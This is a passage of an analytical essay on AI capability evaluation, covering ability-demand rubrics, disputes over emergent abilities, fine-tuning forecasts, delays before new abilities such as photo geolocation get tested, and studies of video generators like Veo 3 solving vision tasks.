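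Microsoft's article about the method, *ADeLe*, reports a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on unfamiliar tasks. That does not match the preprint, where 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks. Accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been 84% accurate.

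An AUROC of 0.75 is good enough to help decide which of fifty suspected capabilities to test first, but not to replace the tests.

### Images, audio and video

The rubrics cover only text. Zhou and colleagues dropped auditory processing from their initial list of abilities and name multimodal systems as a gap. Microsoft writes that the method can be extended to such systems.

A rater might give the pouring test level 2 for both natural science and spatial reasoning. Llama-3.1-405B, with 4.3 for natural science, would seem likely to pass, but it accepts only text, so it cannot hear the clip. An evaluator would need to add a scale for hearing, then use many rated recordings to estimate each model's ability on it.

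There is little published work of this kind. *UNO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that combine sound, pictures and video, looks for a law that links scores on single types of data to scores on combinations. It sorts its tasks by ability, such as matching one audio clip to several images. These categories could be a starting point for rubrics, but they do not specify how much of an ability a task demands.

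In *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty* (2026), a multimodal model estimated what share of test-takers would answer a question about a picture correctly. Its estimates were more accurate when it used both the picture and the wording than when it used either alone. But on 46 held-out questions, the mean squared error was 0.108, which means a typical estimate was off by about 33 percentage points. Six of those questions had pictures in an unsupported format and were given a default estimate of 0.5. If the true shares had been spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every question would have had a lower error, 0.083.

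### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

Forecasting from weaker models to stronger ones works only if performance changes in a regular way. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) gave a reason to doubt that it does. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and it appears once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as accuracy that stays at the level of guessing up to some scale and then rises well above it. If accuracy does change this way, we can't tell from a chance-level score today that a larger model will have the ability.

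Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the effect with a metric of the form xⁿ. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts, its score is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score only from 0.1% to 2.8%, but raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts it from 35% to 90%. Someone who tracked p would have seen the ability coming, even though it would seem to appear suddenly in the score.

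This explains some jumps but probably not all of them. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps were still there. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), object that a smooth metric can improve without any gain in ability. For example, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. On a test where each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A 100% averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither has learned anything about the questions.

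Du and colleagues tie emergence to pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text during its initial training. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they concluded that abilities appear when this loss reaches a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous metrics. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also disputes that predictability depends on the metric, citing modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as counterexamples.

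Ruan and colleagues add that early studies had too few models. When only five models cover a huge range of sizes, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden jump. Using dozens of models, they found smooth curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, and they could often predict the rise from models that scored only slightly above chance.

The practical advice for evaluators is much the same whoever is right. Someone using a ten-digit answer needs all ten digits to be correct, so the useful capability does arrive late. A smoother score is worth recording alongside the all-or-nothing one because it may change earlier. But both scores require questions with known answers.

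### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a signal in models that were still at or near chance. They found that after fine-tuning on a task, weaker models begin to succeed at it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point to weaker models still. They turned this into a forecast:

1. They took snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters at different stages of its training.
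2. They fine-tuned the snapshots on varying amounts of data from the task. The smallest useful sets were often a few hundred examples.
3. They modelled accuracy as a flat line with a bend, accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B. L is the snapshot's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and A and B set the slope and the floor.
4. They let the bend depend on the amount of data D, with E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C, and fitted both formulas to all the results together.
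5. They reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting E is the predicted loss at which models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues then checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four text benchmarks, the forecasts were close to the point at which models began to succeed, but they did not reach far ahead. On MMLU (exam questions), they could predict success in models trained with up to 4.3 times as much compute. The limit was 3.9 times on GSM8K (school mathematics), 2.3 times on a grammar benchmark and 1.9 times on a common-sense one. For capabilities that models have already begun to show, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI forecasts for models trained with 1,000 times as much compute.

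They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 0.16%. They predicted that success would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not verify the prediction.

The worry that fine-tuning may have taught the skill matters less here than in the pouring example, because the forecast is for a model without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues do not know why the shift happens, and they warn that it may not carry over to other model designs or to tasks that combine many skills.

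A developer could try this with pouring by fine-tuning a small audio model on a few hundred clips, but would first need to suspect that the ability exists and record the clips.

### Someone has to describe the task

Demand ratings require the least preparation of these methods, since a rater can work from one written question. An evaluator with a sample question for each of 200 suspected capabilities would need 18 ratings per question, or 3,600 in total, which is a small job for software. The evaluator could then start with the tasks that have both a high predicted chance of success and serious consequences.

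Taking the 200 from a grid of inputs, operations and subjects would not be enough, because a cell is too vague to rate, as CLIP's two surveillance tests showed. A person or a program still has to write the questions. Whole areas of competence may stay unknown because nobody has written questions for them, and an ability profile doesn't help identify those areas. For example, eighteen numbers about a model's reasoning and knowledge would not have led anyone to test it with the sound of a glass being filled.

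## How long does it take for a test to follow a capability?

Somebody has to think of a task before anyone can test for it, and by then people may have been using the model for months. The wait from a model having a capability to developers routinely testing for it has three parts:

- **Discovery delay** runs from the capability's presence in a model to someone noticing it.
- **Construction delay** runs from someone noticing the capability to a valid test for it.
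- **Adoption delay** runs from a valid test to its routine use before release.

Measuring all three requires four dates, some with much better evidence than others. A blog post or news story gives the latest date by which somebody had noticed an ability, though others may have noticed earlier and kept quiet. A published dataset gives the latest date by which a test existed. The best public evidence of routine use is in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, but a company can run tests that it leaves out. The date when a model gained the ability is the hardest to establish.

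### When did the model first have it?

Testers can show that an old model had an ability only once someone knows to look for it. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering. People discovered it long after OpenAI developed GPT-3. Presumably GPT-3 could have done some of this all along, but people hadn't yet learned how to prompt for it.

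After discovering a capability, researchers can test older models to find the earliest one that passes. This gives only the latest possible date for the capability's first appearance, because an even older model might pass with a better prompt. Outsiders can no longer test models that companies have withdrawn.

Matuschak also quotes a press report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic. Amodei recalled that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. The company learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. He worried that a developer could make a model good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

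This is one man's recollection of a model from 2020, and developers test far more thoroughly now. The missed ability was close to one that OpenAI already knew about, and I find that detail the most useful. Its researchers had seen the model write Python, but they didn't know it could make websites until a stranger showed them.

Known cases also understate the discovery delay, because they leave out abilities that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a model has ten unexpected abilities at release. Users notice five after two months, and nobody has noticed the other five after two years. The average delay is two months for the known cases, but at least 13 months for all ten.

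### Photo geolocation, 2021 to 2025

In April 2025 many people were surprised to find that ChatGPT could tell where a photo was taken from what was visible in it. Researchers had known about this kind of ability, called geolocation, for years, and most of the dates are public.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP. The researchers report noticing during development that the model could recognise many places. They built a dataset called Country211 to measure this. They picked out the 211 countries with at least 300 GPS-tagged photos in a public collection of 100 million, then sampled 200 photos per country for training and 100 for testing. The coordinates supplied the right answers, so nobody had to label the photos by hand. Guessing would score about 0.5%, and one of the larger versions of CLIP scored 32.7%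 zero-shot.

The researchers also used IM2GPS, a test from 2008 that measures how far a guess is from the true location. CLIP placed 13.9% of the photos within 1 km and 32.9% within 25 km, similar to several purpose-built systems but behind the best. The researchers had CLIP find the closest match among a million reference photos and used that photo's coordinates as the guess, so this was not a zero-shot result.

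By 2021 OpenAI's researchers had noticed the geolocation ability and had two tests for it. They tested for it again with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists geolocation evaluations next to tests of whether the model could identify people. OpenAI reported that in most cases the model could name the city at best, and warned that the ability could expose people who did not want their location known. Users were already interested too, as a fifth of the prompts OpenAI sampled from early testers were general questions about an image, such as "what", "where" or "who is this?"

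Outside researchers followed with *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (2024), which appeared nine months before the public surprise. It introduced a benchmark of conversations in which a person and GPT-4V try to locate a photo. The researchers chose stock photos that resembled social media posts. They assumed the model could geolocate and asked whether a second model, acting as moderator, could withhold location details finer than a user had agreed to reveal.

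OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both models can crop and enlarge an image and search the web while they reason. Their system card (OpenAI, 2025) has a section on known risks from image inputs. It reports tests for two risks, identifying people in photos and drawing unsupported conclusions about them, such as who looks more dangerous. The section doesn't mention geolocation, although OpenAI had tested for it in 2023. The company may have tested for it again without reporting it there.

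### What the public found

ChatGPT's ability to guess where a photo was taken probably predates the two models that BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) credited with it one day after their release. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* relays the news site TechCrunch's finding that o3 was not much better at this than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. If that is correct, the ability had been in a very widely used product for eleven months. The same post suggests that an example in OpenAI's announcement set off the craze, in which case the ability hardly surprised the company.

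In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes giving o3 a photo of an ordinary street near his home in El Granada, California. o3 spent nearly seven minutes cropping and enlarging parts of the picture, including a car's license plate. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was El Granada. Willison had already been impressed by Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on similar photos, which is further evidence that the ability was not new.

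Willison later realised that o3 had access to his approximate location, so it may not have relied on the photo alone. He tried again with photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, using screenshots to remove any GPS data, and still got convincing answers. A well-designed test would have included this control from the start.

In GeoGuessr, players guess locations from street-level photos. Sam Patterson, a strong player, played five rounds against o3. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 won narrowly on points, although it made the better guess in only two rounds. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in some of the image files. In the example Willison quotes, o3 noticed that coordinates in Bangkok could not belong to a scene in the Andes. Five rounds are far too few to tell who is better, but the false coordinates are a good control because a model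 that relied on them would have guessed the wrong place.

Other users found large errors. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* collects readers' experiments. In one, a reader called Disordered Fermion gave o3 ten photos. It placed central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away, and Buffalo, New York, in South Wales, but it identified the exact resort in a photo from Costa Rica. Fermion thought o3 did best on tourist destinations, where people take a lot of pictures. o3 was off by more than 6,000 km on another reader's photo of a remote part of Kyrgyzstan, and a third reader got poor results with streets in Siberia.

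Sorting Fermion's ten results by distance, as IM2GPS does, gives a rough comparison with CLIP:

| Guess within | CLIP on IM2GPS, 2021 | o3 on Fermion's photos, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 33% | 4 of 10 |
| 200 km | 43% | 4 of 10 |
| 750 km | 62% | 6 of 10 |
| 2,500 km | 79% | 7 of 10 |

These results don't show that o3 was no better than CLIP, because Fermion's photos may have been much harder, ten is a tiny sample, and CLIP had a million reference photos. For the same reasons, experiments like Fermion's couldn't show how much the ability had improved.

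The scoring was also inconsistent. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* reports five right answers out of eight. The five include a guess in Athens that was a mile off, which the reviewer marked "almost", but not a guess in Prague that was a 12-minute walk off. If naming the right city or immediate area were enough, the score would be six. The reviewer could have avoided this problem by setting the permitted error in advance.

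Two benchmarks from around that time provide steadier evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best models on GeoBench were about level with professional players, and a Gemini model was ahead of o3. On DeepGuessr, o1 came first, with Gemini and o3 close behind, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did almost as well. One reader, Daniel Kang, argued that OpenAI had probably trained o3 on tasks like GeoGuessr because their answers are easy to check. The blog's author found this plausible but noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably had less of that training, also scored well on DeepGuessr. Their scores are also consistent with TechCrunch's finding that o3 was not a big step up.

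### Was the missing step the idea or the routine?

The idea of a geolocation test existed well before 2025. IM2GPS was 17 years old by then, Country211 was four, and OpenAI had named the privacy risk in 2023. The delay from building a test was close to zero, because many photos with GPS coordinates already existed.

The adoption delay is harder to judge. More than two and a half years passed between CLIP's announcement and the GPT-4V system card, but GPT-4V was a new kind of product for OpenAI, and the company did test geolocation before its broad release. However, OpenAI does not seem to have repeated the same test on each later model. If it had done so and published the scores, anyone could have checked whether o3 was a large or small improvement at geolocation.

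A defender of OpenAI could object that earlier tests had not measured the ability people noticed in 2025, because o3 could also enlarge details and search the web. Country211 scores only the country, so a model that could name the street would get no extra credit. I think this objection is partly right. IM2GPS does measure whether a guess falls within 1 km, but its photos had been public for so long that a model might have seen them in training. To test o3 well, somebody would have had to update the test with fresh photos and finer distances, but that is much less work than thinking of geolocation in the first place.

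The length of the delay also depends on who is discovering the capability. OpenAI's researchers knew about geolocation in 2021, and many users learned of it in 2025. The company's statement to TechCrunch, which PetaPixel reprinted, lists finding locations in emergencies among the uses of the new models. For someone who posts holiday photos online, the relevant delay was the time until the public knew.

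### A model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, describe mathematically how late testers notice that AI systems have crossed a danger threshold. They make four main assumptions:

- A single number, y, measures how dangerous a capability is, and each test aims at some level of y.
- At time t, AI systems have reached a true level y_t, which the testers cannot see. Tests aimed above y_t always come back negative, so there are no false alarms.
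- Tests aimed at or below y_t can miss. The test sensitivity r(y) is the rate at which tests detect danger around level y.
- The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test has detected.

The chance that the estimate is no higher than some level x is then

F(x) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from x to y_t

The integral adds up all the test sensitivity between x and the truth. The more there is, the less likely it is that every test in that range missed. If the sensitivity is a constant k and the threshold is y\*, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is

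1 − exp( −k · (y_t − y\*) )

This is zero when systems cross the threshold. One unit past the threshold, it is 86% for k = 2 but only 39% for k = 0.5.

In the researchers' illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one unit per time step, and the threshold is 5. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. (Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their published figures.) When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the average lag is 0.5 steps for the more sensitive set and 1.5 steps for the less sensitive one. The less sensitive set misses the crossing a little under 10% of the time.

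Next they suppose that the evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity there drops to 0.1 for both sets. The weaker set then has a total sensitivity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 between the threshold and the top of the scale, and it misses the crossing exp(−0.9), or about 41%, of the time. The stronger set misses it only about 9% of the time, because it has a good chance of detecting the danger between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies beyond the point where good testing stops, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

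Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their budget between tests near the current estimated level of capability and tests well above it. They also worry about competition between developers. If companies invest in tests early and then cut back, the estimates will look accurate for a while and then fail once systems' abilities exceed what the tests can measure.

Geolocation fits this scheme fairly well if we order the levels as country, city and street. Country211 tests the country level, and OpenAI's 2023 evaluation placed GPT-4V at about the city level. To detect the move to street level, testers needed a test that could measure street-level ability, and they had to keep running it.

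The model measures lag in units of AI progress rather than calendar time, so a lag of 1.5 means nine months if a unit takes six months and four and a half months if it takes three. In the second case the testers find out sooner, but the systems are just as far past the threshold. The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that sensitivities are difficult to infer from real evaluations and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice.

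The model has a more basic gap for capabilities that nobody has thought of, because it assumes that someone has already identified the danger and placed it on the scale. If nobody has, the sensitivity is zero and the expected wait is infinite. The model is therefore more useful for understanding how tests are built and adopted than how dangers are discovered.

### A delay of 210 days

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model with an unexpected ability, and someone notices it after 60 days. A team then takes 90 days to build and check a test. The developer runs pre-release tests every 120 days, so if the team is equally likely to finish at any point between two rounds, the new test waits 60 days on average. The three delays add up to an average of 60 + 90 + 60 = 210 days, with a range of 150 to 270 depending on when the team finishes.

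Suppose also that a new model takes the lead in the industry every seven weeks, or about four times in 210 days. The table shows what happens if the developer shortens only one of the delays.

| Change | Notice | Build | Average wait | Total days | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 60 | 210 | 4.3 |
| Test rounds every 30 days | 60 | 90 | 15 | 165 | 3.4 |
| Test built in half the time | 60 | 45 | 60 | 165 | 3.4 |
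| Ability noticed on the first day | 0 | 90 | 60 | 150 | 3.1 |

Counting new leading models is a rough way to measure the delay, because a new leader may come from another company and may have few abilities that the last one lacked. A late test is still useful, since later models will probably have the ability too. But if a developer shortens only one of the delays, the lead will still change about three times before the test becomes routine.

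Even the most frequent rounds would not have helped with geolocation if the test was not on their lists. A team with a finished test also does not have to wait for the next round. On day 150, it can run the test on the model people are already using.

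## What happened when researchers asked a video generator to solve vision problems?

Some researchers had known about geolocation for years before the public noticed it. Researchers found dozens of abilities at once in Google's video generator Veo 3 after its release, and published enough detail to show how they looked for them.

Google announced its video generator Veo 3 in May 2025 and released it in July. In September, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that it could also outline the objects in a photo, steer a mouse through a maze and fill in a simple Sudoku. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, wrote that nobody had trained it for these tasks. That claim is about what Google intended, but web-scale training video may well include clips of people solving mazes.

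The public learned of these abilities about four months after Google announced Veo 3, though people at Google may have noticed them sooner. Veo 2, which Google had announced in December 2024, could already solve a few small mazes, so at least one of the abilities predates Veo 3.

### Twelve videos for each task

Veo accepts a picture and a written instruction, uses the picture as the first frame and generates eight seconds of video. The researchers tested it on vision problems by supplying a picture of each problem and asking for a video in which the solution appears. For edge detection, they asked Veo to turn the edges in a photo into black outlines and fade out everything else. They could then take a frame of the video as the answer.

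They tried 62 tasks in this way, generated 12 videos for each, and judged for themselves which videos succeeded. The tasks fell into four groups: perceiving a scene, modeling how it behaves (such as whether a rock sinks), manipulating it, and reasoning over several steps. The researchers took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 has the ability, and a rate near 1 as a sign that it does the task reliably.

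Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo 12 times out of 12, but popped numbered bubbles in the right order only once. It succeeded at least once on every one of the 62 tasks except interpreting an ink blot, which has no right answer. But the researchers put the tasks it failed in a separate appendix, so this record partly reflects how they sorted the tasks. The appendix describes 16 sets of failures, including judging depth, tying a knot, folding laundry and finding the word CHEAT in a grid of letters, but doesn't give success rates.

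### Seven larger tests

The 62 tasks took only 744 of the 18,384 videos. The other 17,640 went into seven tasks that the researchers measured properly, an average of 2,520 videos per task. It is sensible to look briefly at many tasks and spend most of the effort measuring a few.

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten tries | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | Veo 2: 14% |
| Detecting edges (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | Best specialist system: 0.90 |
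| Segmentation, green background (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | Google's image editor Nano Banana: 0.73 |
| Segmentation, white background | 0.66 | |
| Lining up all the animals in a photo | 93% | Guessing the number: 69% |

Segmentation means coloring in each object in a photo, and the score measures how well the colored areas overlap with the true ones. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that Veo 3 did better with a green background because green screens are common in video. On edge detection, Veo 3 traced leaves and tire treads that the human annotators had left out of the reference answers. The scoring counted these as errors, which Wiedemer and colleagues think partly explains the lower score.

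Best-of-ten scores make a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 14% chance of solving a maze on each attempt would also score 78%. The animal test is scored by counting the animals in the last frame, and each photo had between one and nine. Ten random guesses from one to nine would include the right number 69% of the time, so 93% is less impressive than it looks.

The wording of the prompt made an even bigger difference. In the symmetry test, Veo 3 had to complete the right half of a grid to mirror the left. The researchers tried ten wordings and scored a single attempt with each. Success ranged from 8% to 48% on familiar shapes, and from 4% to 68% on random patterns. The prompt that scored 4% was a request for an animation completing the pattern, with no mention of symmetry, so its low score is unsurprising. But a prompt that clearly explained the mirroring still scored only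 8%.

Veo 3 also had a consistent bias on visual analogies. The researchers showed it an object before and after a change and asked it to make the same change to another object. It managed some changes of color and size, but for rotations and reflections it scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It tended to turn or flip the object along the wrong axis, so taking the most common answer from up to ten attempts made those scores worse, while a best-of-ten score would have hidden the bias.

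### The language model that rewrites the prompt

The researchers ran Veo 3 through a Google service in which a language model rewrites each prompt before the video model receives it. The language model could solve a puzzle and put the answer in the new prompt, leaving the video model only to draw it. Wiedemer and colleagues think this probably happened with the Sudoku. They treated the two models as one system, which fairly describes what a customer gets but makes it harder to credit the video model with the reasoning.

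As a control, they gave the starting picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that accepts images, and found that it could not reliably solve three of the tasks on its own (mazes, symmetry and steering a robot to a marked area). The rewriter therefore probably did not supply those answers, as long as it is no better at such tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control does not cover the other tasks. Running every task with the rewriter switched off would be a cleaner control, but the study reports no such run. Google's documentation has a page about switching it off, though this may not have been possible for Veo 3.

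Later experiments suggest that a rewriter can help, but that the video model still needs considerable skill to carry out a solution, even when a language model has already solved the puzzle. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) describes training a rewriter for Wan2.2, an open video generator. With rewards for correct solutions, for keeping to the user's intent and for matching the image, the system scored 44.5 on *V-ReasonBench* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for video generators, compared with 40.3 without those rewards. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote the intended solution into the prompt as explicitly as they could. Some generators improved, but they often still failed to show the whole solution.

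### What does one success in twelve show?

The published success rates show how many tasks Veo 3 would have passed under stricter rules. The table leaves out the ink blot.

| Successes required | All tasks (61) | Reasoning tasks (15) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 12 | 61 | 15 |
| At least 6 of 12 | 41 | 7 |
| At least 11 of 12 | 19 | 2 |
| All 12 | 13 | 1 |

The top row is a reasonable guide to whether an ability is worth investigating, but the bottom two rows are more relevant to whether Veo 3 can be relied on for reasoning.

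A single success is stronger evidence when luck is unlikely to explain it. In one task, a hand had to put three pieces into three holes of matching shapes. If Veo 3 had put one piece in each hole at random, it would have got all three right in one video out of six on average, with an 89% chance of at least one success in 12 videos. It succeeded in three of the 12, compared with the two expected from random placement. This is good evidence that Veo 3 can show a hand placing pieces, but very weak evidence that it can match shapes. It succeeded only twice on the maze with the mouse, but a mouse wandering at random would rarely reach the cheese without crossing a wall.

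Twelve failures would not have shown that an ability was missing either, since a model that succeeds one time in five could still fail all 12. Poor prompt wording makes this more likely. The worst wording for random symmetry patterns worked 4% of the time, so 12 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time, which would almost never happen with the best wording. A tester who happened to choose the worst wording would probably have recorded symmetry as a failure.

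For this reason, Wiedemer and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, including on the tasks in the failure appendix. The argument is sound, but it means that no number of failures counts as evidence against an ability such as folding laundry, even though one success counts as evidence for it. In practice, testers have to decide in advance how many prompts and attempts they will try before they treat an ability as absent.

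### A less favorable verdict a month later

In October 2025, Guo, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Humanity's Sixth Sense*) examined the same model in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* and concluded that video generators were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. They turned their cases into a benchmark, MME-CoF, with 59 items in 12 categories, including following a path, folding shapes, physics, counting, reading charts, using a computer screen and examining medical scans.

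Five experts chose most of the cases from existing benchmarks and wrote the prompts, and colleagues checked each prompt for clarity. The researchers generated six videos per prompt and rated the results good, moderate or bad, using separate definitions for each category. They also recorded the share of the six that succeeded. A video usually had to be smooth and stable as well as correct to be rated good.

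Veo 3 did well when the target stood out or the task took one simple step. It failed on long routes with many branches, gears that had to mesh, and small or partly hidden objects. When it zoomed in on medical scans, it distorted the organs. In a task about handling a cucumber, it made a new cucumber appear instead of using the one in the picture.

The researchers compared six generators by having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every video from 0 to 4 on five qualities. OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and Veo 3 averaged 1.45. These averages are hard to interpret because they mix reasoning with appearance. Kling v1 scored 0.01 for following instructions but 2.43 for visual stability, which made up about three quarters of its total.

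### How much of the disagreement is about standards?

The two studies' findings are fairly similar. Both found that Veo 3 could handle simple scenes and short puzzles but was unreliable on longer ones and had trouble with depth. The DeepMind researchers called its performance "far from perfect", and Guo and colleagues saw encouraging signs. Both studies can be right if a capability means doing a task at a stated success rate under stated conditions. MME-CoF does not contradict the finding that Veo 3 solves 78% of 5×5 mazes when given ten tries and a carefully chosen prompt.

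The number of attempts accounts for some of the difference. If Veo 3 completes a task once in 12 tries on average, a set of six videos would show no success 59% of the time. Some of the difference also comes from whether the scoring covers the whole video or only the result. In the DeepMind study, Veo 3 used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium in 11 of 12 videos, but something passed through the glass in all but one of them.

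*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on 50 tasks in which the steps matter. Veo 3.1, the next version, got 66% right when the researchers looked only at the last frame and 30% when they looked at the whole video. Sora 2 got 70% and 24%. On the full benchmark, a video passes only if it reaches the goal and no sampled frame breaks a rule. Veo 3.1 passed 20.3% of the time in one attempt and 43.2% within eight. Its pass rate fell from 28.2% when the researchers checked one frame every two seconds to 15.4% when they checked two frames every second, because checking more frames catches more violations.

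Suppose a video shows a red circle reaching the end of a maze after clipping through a wall once, and the test has four rules. Three ways of scoring give very different results:

- **Last frame only.** The video passes, because the circle is on the goal.
- **The *VIPER* rule.** The video fails, provided that one of the sampled frames shows the clipping.
- **The *VGI-Bench* rule.** The score is completion times the average over the rules, where a rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1). This gives 1 × (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4, or 87.5%.

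*V-ReasonBench* scores videos mainly by their last frame. This is quick and works well enough for a task like removing a background, but for a maze it can pass a video that did not solve the puzzle. The DeepMind researchers avoided this in their larger maze test by checking every frame for illegal moves, though they were lenient about the number of attempts.

The disagreement is partly about standards, but Guo and colleagues also included harder material, such as the medical scans. Wiedemer and colleagues also predicted that video models will probably replace most specialized vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough, and counting successes in 2025 could not settle whether they will.

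### Newer generators

*VGI-Bench* (He and colleagues, August 2026) has 27 tasks, including mazes, untying knots and stacking objects. Seedance 2.0 from ByteDance came first with 51.0, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The benchmark includes a task only if at least one current generator solved an easy example and at least one failed. This makes it good at separating models but pushes scores toward the middle, so 51.0 does not mean that Seedance 2.0 can do half of all visual tasks.

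The ranking of the models also depends on the test. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* gives Veo 3.1 a score of 3.55 and Seedance 2.0 a score of 3.52 on VWG-Bench, practically a tie. *RigidBench* (2026), which tests how solid objects move, reports a complete reversal between two measures. A faster version of Seedance 2.0 had the lowest error in the objects' paths through space, but both Seedance versions scored worse than every other model on image similarity in at least 91% of the examples.

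The visual quality of a generated video is a poor guide to how well the model reasons. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the older generator Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its process but 1.6% for reaching the right result. *MME-CoF-Pro* (2026), a larger benchmark with 303 items, also reports that reasoning is weak and unrelated to video quality.

Software does much of the judging in these studies, and it makes mistakes. He et al. asked people and their automatic judge which of two videos was better, and the judge agreed with people 73.2% of the time. When they used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, agreement was 47.9%, about the same as chance. Small differences between generators on such benchmarks therefore deserve little weight.

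Researchers also disagree about how the generators reach their answers. Wiedemer and colleagues proposed a "chain of frames", in which the model works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model reasons in steps. But these generators are mostly diffusion models, which start with noise and clean up the whole clip over many passes. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) argues that the model reasons mainly across these passes. Early passes can show several routes through a maze at once, and later ones discard all but one. He and colleagues looked at the passes of four open generators and found that a wrong solution almost never turned into a right one. Testers should therefore be careful about treating the frames as a record of how the model solved the problem.

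Better elicitation has raised some scores. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that a generator did better when it was given worked examples and when several of its attempts were combined. Fine-tuning can raise scores further, but it may be teaching the model the task rather than bringing out an ability it already had. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) fine-tuned Wan2.2 on a million synthetic examples. When He and colleagues tested this version, they found that its score had risen from 15.3 to 55.8 on tasks with the same structure as the training examples, but only from 29.2 to 35.4 on tasks with a different structure.

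DeepMind's forecast has so far held up better for perception than for reasoning. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) presents Vision Banana, a lightly tuned version of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. It beat two specialist models, SAM 3 on several segmentation tasks and Depth Anything 3 at estimating distances. Depth was the first item in the Veo 3 study's failure appendix. Vision Banana is a different model and had extra training, so its results do not show that Veo 3 could judge depth all along. But its makers say the tuning only taught it to present its answers as colored pixels, and one of Veo 3's problems with depth was that it could not use the color scale the researchers gave it.

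## How do people find capabilities worth testing before the public does?

People can look for untested capabilities by starting from a feared harm, filling in a map of tasks, giving outside experts early access, exploring with no fixed task, or studying how people use a model. The abilities each method can find depend largely on what testers must know beforehand.

| Method | What testers must know first | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
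|---|---|---|---|
| Work back from a harm | The harm and the skills behind it | Experts to write and check questions | Harmless abilities and unforeseen harms |
| Fill in a taxonomy | The categories of task | Many annotators | Abilities with no category |
| Give experts early access | Which fields matter | Expert time before release | Fields with no expert |
| Explore freely | Almost nothing | Long hours with no promised result | How often an ability works |
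| Read real use | Almost nothing | Users' privacy, and a model already in use | Rare uses |

### Working back from a harm

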